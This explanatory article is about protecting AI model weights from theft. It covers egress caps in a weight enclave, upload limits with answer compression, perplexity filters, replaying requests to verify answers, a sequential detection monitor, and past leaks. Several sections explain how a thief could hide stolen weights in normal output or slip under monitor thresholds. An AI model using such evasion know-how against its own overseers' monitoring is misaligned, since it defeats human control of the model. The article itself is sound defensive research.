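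This matters for egress limits because those three companies also offer Claude through their own cloud services, so their networks have to be secure too. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security. Its examples include multi-factor authentication, audit logs and penetration tests but not bandwidth limits, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

### A hard cap at Security Level 5

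The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to Rinberg and colleagues' summary, a level 1 system can probably stop amateurs, and a level 3 system can probably stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 is meant to stop most of their top-priority operations.

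The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns level 5 into detailed requirements, which they want developers to be able to meet by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, credits RAND with the blueprint for protecting model weights. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former security chief at Google DeepMind for contributing to the draft, but note that these contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

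In the draft, every system that needs direct access to the weights sits in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and this cap is supposed to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media. Each developer sets its own cap, based on the model's size and how long a theft should take. For the theft of a 1 TB model to take at least a year, for instance, the cap would have to be about 2.7 GB a day, or 250 kbit/s.

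Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers could work within such a cap by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing the model's written reasoning before sending its answers, or sending only summaries of results. The cap would most restrict training spread over several sites, because the machines have to exchange very large updates. They speculate that couriers could carry these updates between sites once a day, and their draft lists the problem among its open questions.

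The design also depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave. If they aren't, the draft proposes other controls. The assumption is plausible for the draft's main use case, a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. 2.7 GB a day is more than a billion tokens (words or parts of words), at about two bytes each.

A classifier would have little to distinguish at the enclave's boundary, because all traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Inside the enclave, the AI chips also encrypt their data before the host computer can read it. A byte test at either point could only confirm that the encryption is working. To detect theft, the draft supplements the cap with bandwidth accounting, monitoring for hidden data and analysis of traffic patterns.

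### Upload limits for a public service

A company that sells access to its model has to send out far more text than a research group does. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that an upload limit might work even for such a company. If all the text a model ever produces takes up less space than its weights, the developer could cap total uploads below the size of the weights. Even a thief who controlled every server behind the cap couldn't then get the whole model out through the network.

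Under a common rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. Greenblatt argues that if they expected customers to use vastly more tokens than that, they would do better to spend more on training a better model. He therefore expects a company's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly far fewer. The upper end of that range, 2,000 tokens per weight, would be much too many for the scheme, but most of these tokens are probably prompts from customers, which don't have to leave the data centre.

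He then works through an example with a future model whose weights take up 100 TB. In the example, the model writes a book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. Whether the books take up more space than the weights depends on how well the developer can compress the books.

| Space per token | Size of all the books | Compared with the 100 TB of weights |
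|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (uncompressed) | 1,600 TB | 16 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | the same size |
| 0.1 bits | 10 TB | a tenth of the size |

Greenblatt uses the last row, which he calls optimistic. In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger compressed the answers of small language models to less than 1 bit per token, but 0.1 bits seemed unachievable without further measures. Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves would have to get past a data centre's physical security. He gave compression and upload limits about a 60% chance of at least being a useful defence.

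Later estimates of both sizes are less favourable. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about 1 TB. At those sizes, a limit just high enough for normal business would let a thief send out the whole model in a day. The 100 TB model in Greenblatt's example was a projection, far larger than Kimi K3 at 1.56 TB.

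Rinberg's text estimate contains an error, though it may not matter much. He starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes per token, that is 2 TB, but Rinberg gives 500 GB. He then assumes that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, which gives 4 TB a day with the correct conversion. If only a tenth of the tokens are output, as a reader suggests in a comment on the post, the result is 0.8 TB, close to the original estimate.

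**Limits for each site.** A large company could limit outgoing data separately at each of its data centres, which would slow a thief who may control only one. The same commenter estimates that Google's models produced about 7 TB of text a day in July 2025. If that were the company-wide limit, a thief could take a 1 TB model in 3.4 hours. Divided equally among ten data centres, the limit would be 700 GB a day at each, and a thief at one site would need 1.4 days. Separate limits add no delay if the thief controls all ten sites, and the delay shrinks as traffic grows. For 2026 the commenter estimates 1 to 10 TB of text per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for a model's weights, so the theft would likely take about a day.

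**Compressing the answers.** Greenblatt proposed that the developer run a weaker model, one whose theft it could accept, at both ends of the connection that has the data limit. This model predicts each token of an answer, and the sender transmits only the corrections, so predictable words take almost no data. The developer can then set a lower limit without delaying customers' answers.

Rinberg and four co-authors tested this and two more radical methods. In the simplest, a general-purpose language model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size. Adding small components trained on particular topics reduced that to 9%. The researchers also had a model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression, which reduced answers to mathematics and coding problems to about 3%.

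In the most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model sends only its replies, so only ten bits count against the limit. This corrected 23% to 72% of the problems the small model had got wrong on easier tests, but only 7% to 38% on harder ones. Rinberg doesn't consider the method ready for use, because it often fails.

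| Method | Compressed size | Time for a 1 TB model to leave, if normal output is 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
| General language model | 18% | 5.6 days |
| With add-ons for each topic | 9% | 11 days |
| Shortened answers (mathematics and code) | 3% | 33 days |
| Ten questions, if it always worked | 0.4% or less | 250 days or more |

The times in the table are one day divided by the compressed size. Rinberg gives a more cautious figure of 20 days for shortened answers. The methods were run on different kinds of text, so their results aren't exactly comparable. The times also assume that the thief can't shrink the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) finds that weights can be made much smaller than the version a developer serves, so a theft would take less time under any limit.

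A thief who used the entire limit would leave no room for customers' answers. Another comment on Rinberg's post points out that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The risk therefore depends on how much spare capacity the limit leaves. If a service normally sends 1 TB a day and may send 1.2 TB, a thief could take 0.2 TB a day without displacing any answers, and would need five days to take a 1 TB model.

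The spare capacity is larger if the developer limits only the speed of the connection, which has to be fast enough for the busiest hour. If traffic at that hour is twice the average, half the capacity is free over the day, and the time falls back to one day. A developer can avoid this by allowing short bursts but capping the daily total.

Greenblatt adds that customers would probably notice if a thief tampered with a large share of their answers, which makes it harder to use the capacity that legitimate answers take up.

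Compression makes a byte classifier useless on the limited link. The methods in the first rows of the table use arithmetic coding, whose output seemed perfectly random in Klein and Shapira's comparison. A classifier would probably label every customer's answer "encrypted", so an alarm based on that label would go off constantly.

### Checking whether the answers are genuine

Another approach is to check the answers themselves. The language-model filter for surprising text, which Rinberg and colleagues regard as only a first defence, goes back to a proposal of July 2024 by Karvonen, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. A small model calculates the perplexity of everything that leaves the servers:

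$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the small model assigned to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would typically have a perplexity of at least 100,000. The filter blocks or flags text whose perplexity is above some threshold. It can run on stored copies to avoid delaying answers, but it has to process the text before any compression.

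Karvonen argues that the filter can tolerate many false alarms. If the developer let through 100 MB of flagged text a day, stealing a 2 TB model that way would take 20,000 days. However, 100 MB is only 0.01% of the output of a service that sends 1 TB a day. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of that output, the developer would have to let through 10 GB of legitimate text a day, and the time would fall to 200 days. The calculation also leaves out stolen data that the filter fails to flag. Karvonen expects images and sound to be harder to filter.

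An encrypted-or-compressed test would add nothing to such a filter, since a basic check for valid text already catches raw ciphertext.

**Replaying requests.** Rinberg and colleagues propose a stricter check, which tests whether the developer's own model would have given this particular answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server then picks one using random numbers. If those numbers come from a recorded starting value, called a seed, a second server with the same model and seed should pick the same tokens.

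In their design, the system that handles customers' requests records each request, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then repeats a random sample of the requests and compares the results. The server can run each finished answer through the model in a single pass, which is considerably faster than generating it again one token at a time.

Even without tampering, answers don't always match exactly, because computers round numbers and small differences in the order of calculation can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely each token was under normal variation and flags those that were too unlikely.

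Using one open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information to carry stolen weights. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then a newer model may have made the stolen one much less valuable.

The guarantee holds only if the trusted server and the records are secure, nobody can predict which requests the server will repeat, and the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as an employee's laptop. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because it is below 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in the introduction. It seems to apply to single tokens, so even at 0.01%, an honest answer of 1,000 tokens would have about a 10% chance of containing a flagged one.

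**Adding up the evidence.** In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, presented a version that combines evidence from many answers. For each answer $j$, the monitor records $A_j=1$ if it contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and $A_j=0$ otherwise. From trusted traffic it already has a cautious upper estimate, $q$, of how often honest answers do this. The evidence starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

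$$E_j = 1+\lambda_j\,(A_j-q)$$

The monitor sets the weight $\lambda_j$ using only earlier answers. With $q=0.05$ and $\lambda_j=10$, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 10.5 and an ordinary one halves it. Three suspicious answers in a row would raise the evidence from 1 to more than 1,000, past the alarm threshold of 200.

For honest traffic, the expected value of each factor is at most 1. Ville's inequality then implies at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance that the evidence ever reaches 200, however long the monitor runs. Another 0.5% covers the chance that $q$ is too low, which brings the total to 1%. The real system runs seven such calculations with different definitions of a suspicious mismatch and averages the results.

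A developer that monitored 1,000 servers separately could therefore expect at most about ten of them ever to raise a false alarm. The byte classifiers on the invented network would raise hundreds of thousands of false alarms a day. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and hardware stay similar to those in the trusted traffic, so a change in any of them may require recalibration.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the monitor detected every simulated theft, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. They compared it with a rule based on Rinberg and colleagues' single-token method, which raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That rule missed all of these thefts and raised a false alarm on every honest stream. The monitor's lack of false alarms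 is less impressive than it sounds, because the 1,000 honest streams for each model were resampled from a small set of answers.

The monitor did less well against attackers who knew the seeds, missing some thefts that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token, at least within the test's 250 answers. On a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, a leak of 0.03 bits per token would be about 1.9 GB a day, so stealing a 1 TB model would take almost a year and a half. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a leak this slow is still fast enough to steal passwords and other small secrets.

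Byte statistics can't strengthen this check, because the evidence lies in which words the model should have chosen.

### Known leaks and intrusions

Some well-known leaks began outside the developer's network. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised version of one of Mistral's models. Both companies had shared the weights deliberately, so a perfect detector on their own networks would have recorded only an approved transfer, and the leaks became known because the files appeared in public.

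Intruders can also use a model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 case in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The access stayed open for several weeks.

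Anthropic learned of the incident in April from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. An egress limit or a byte classifier probably would not have helped, because the contractors received ordinary answers through an ordinary interface. Greenblatt had noted that upload limits leave open the risk of unmonitored use of a model, though he considered this less serious than losing the weights. Anthropic has since reported more thorough monitoring and set security requirements for some outside partners.

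These cases are too few to show how well network monitoring works against weight theft. The public record may also be incomplete, since it would omit thefts that nobody noticed or that companies kept quiet. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include the unauthorised exfiltration of a model's weights. If developers had to publish an account of each such incident, including how they discovered it, outsiders could begin to judge which controls work.
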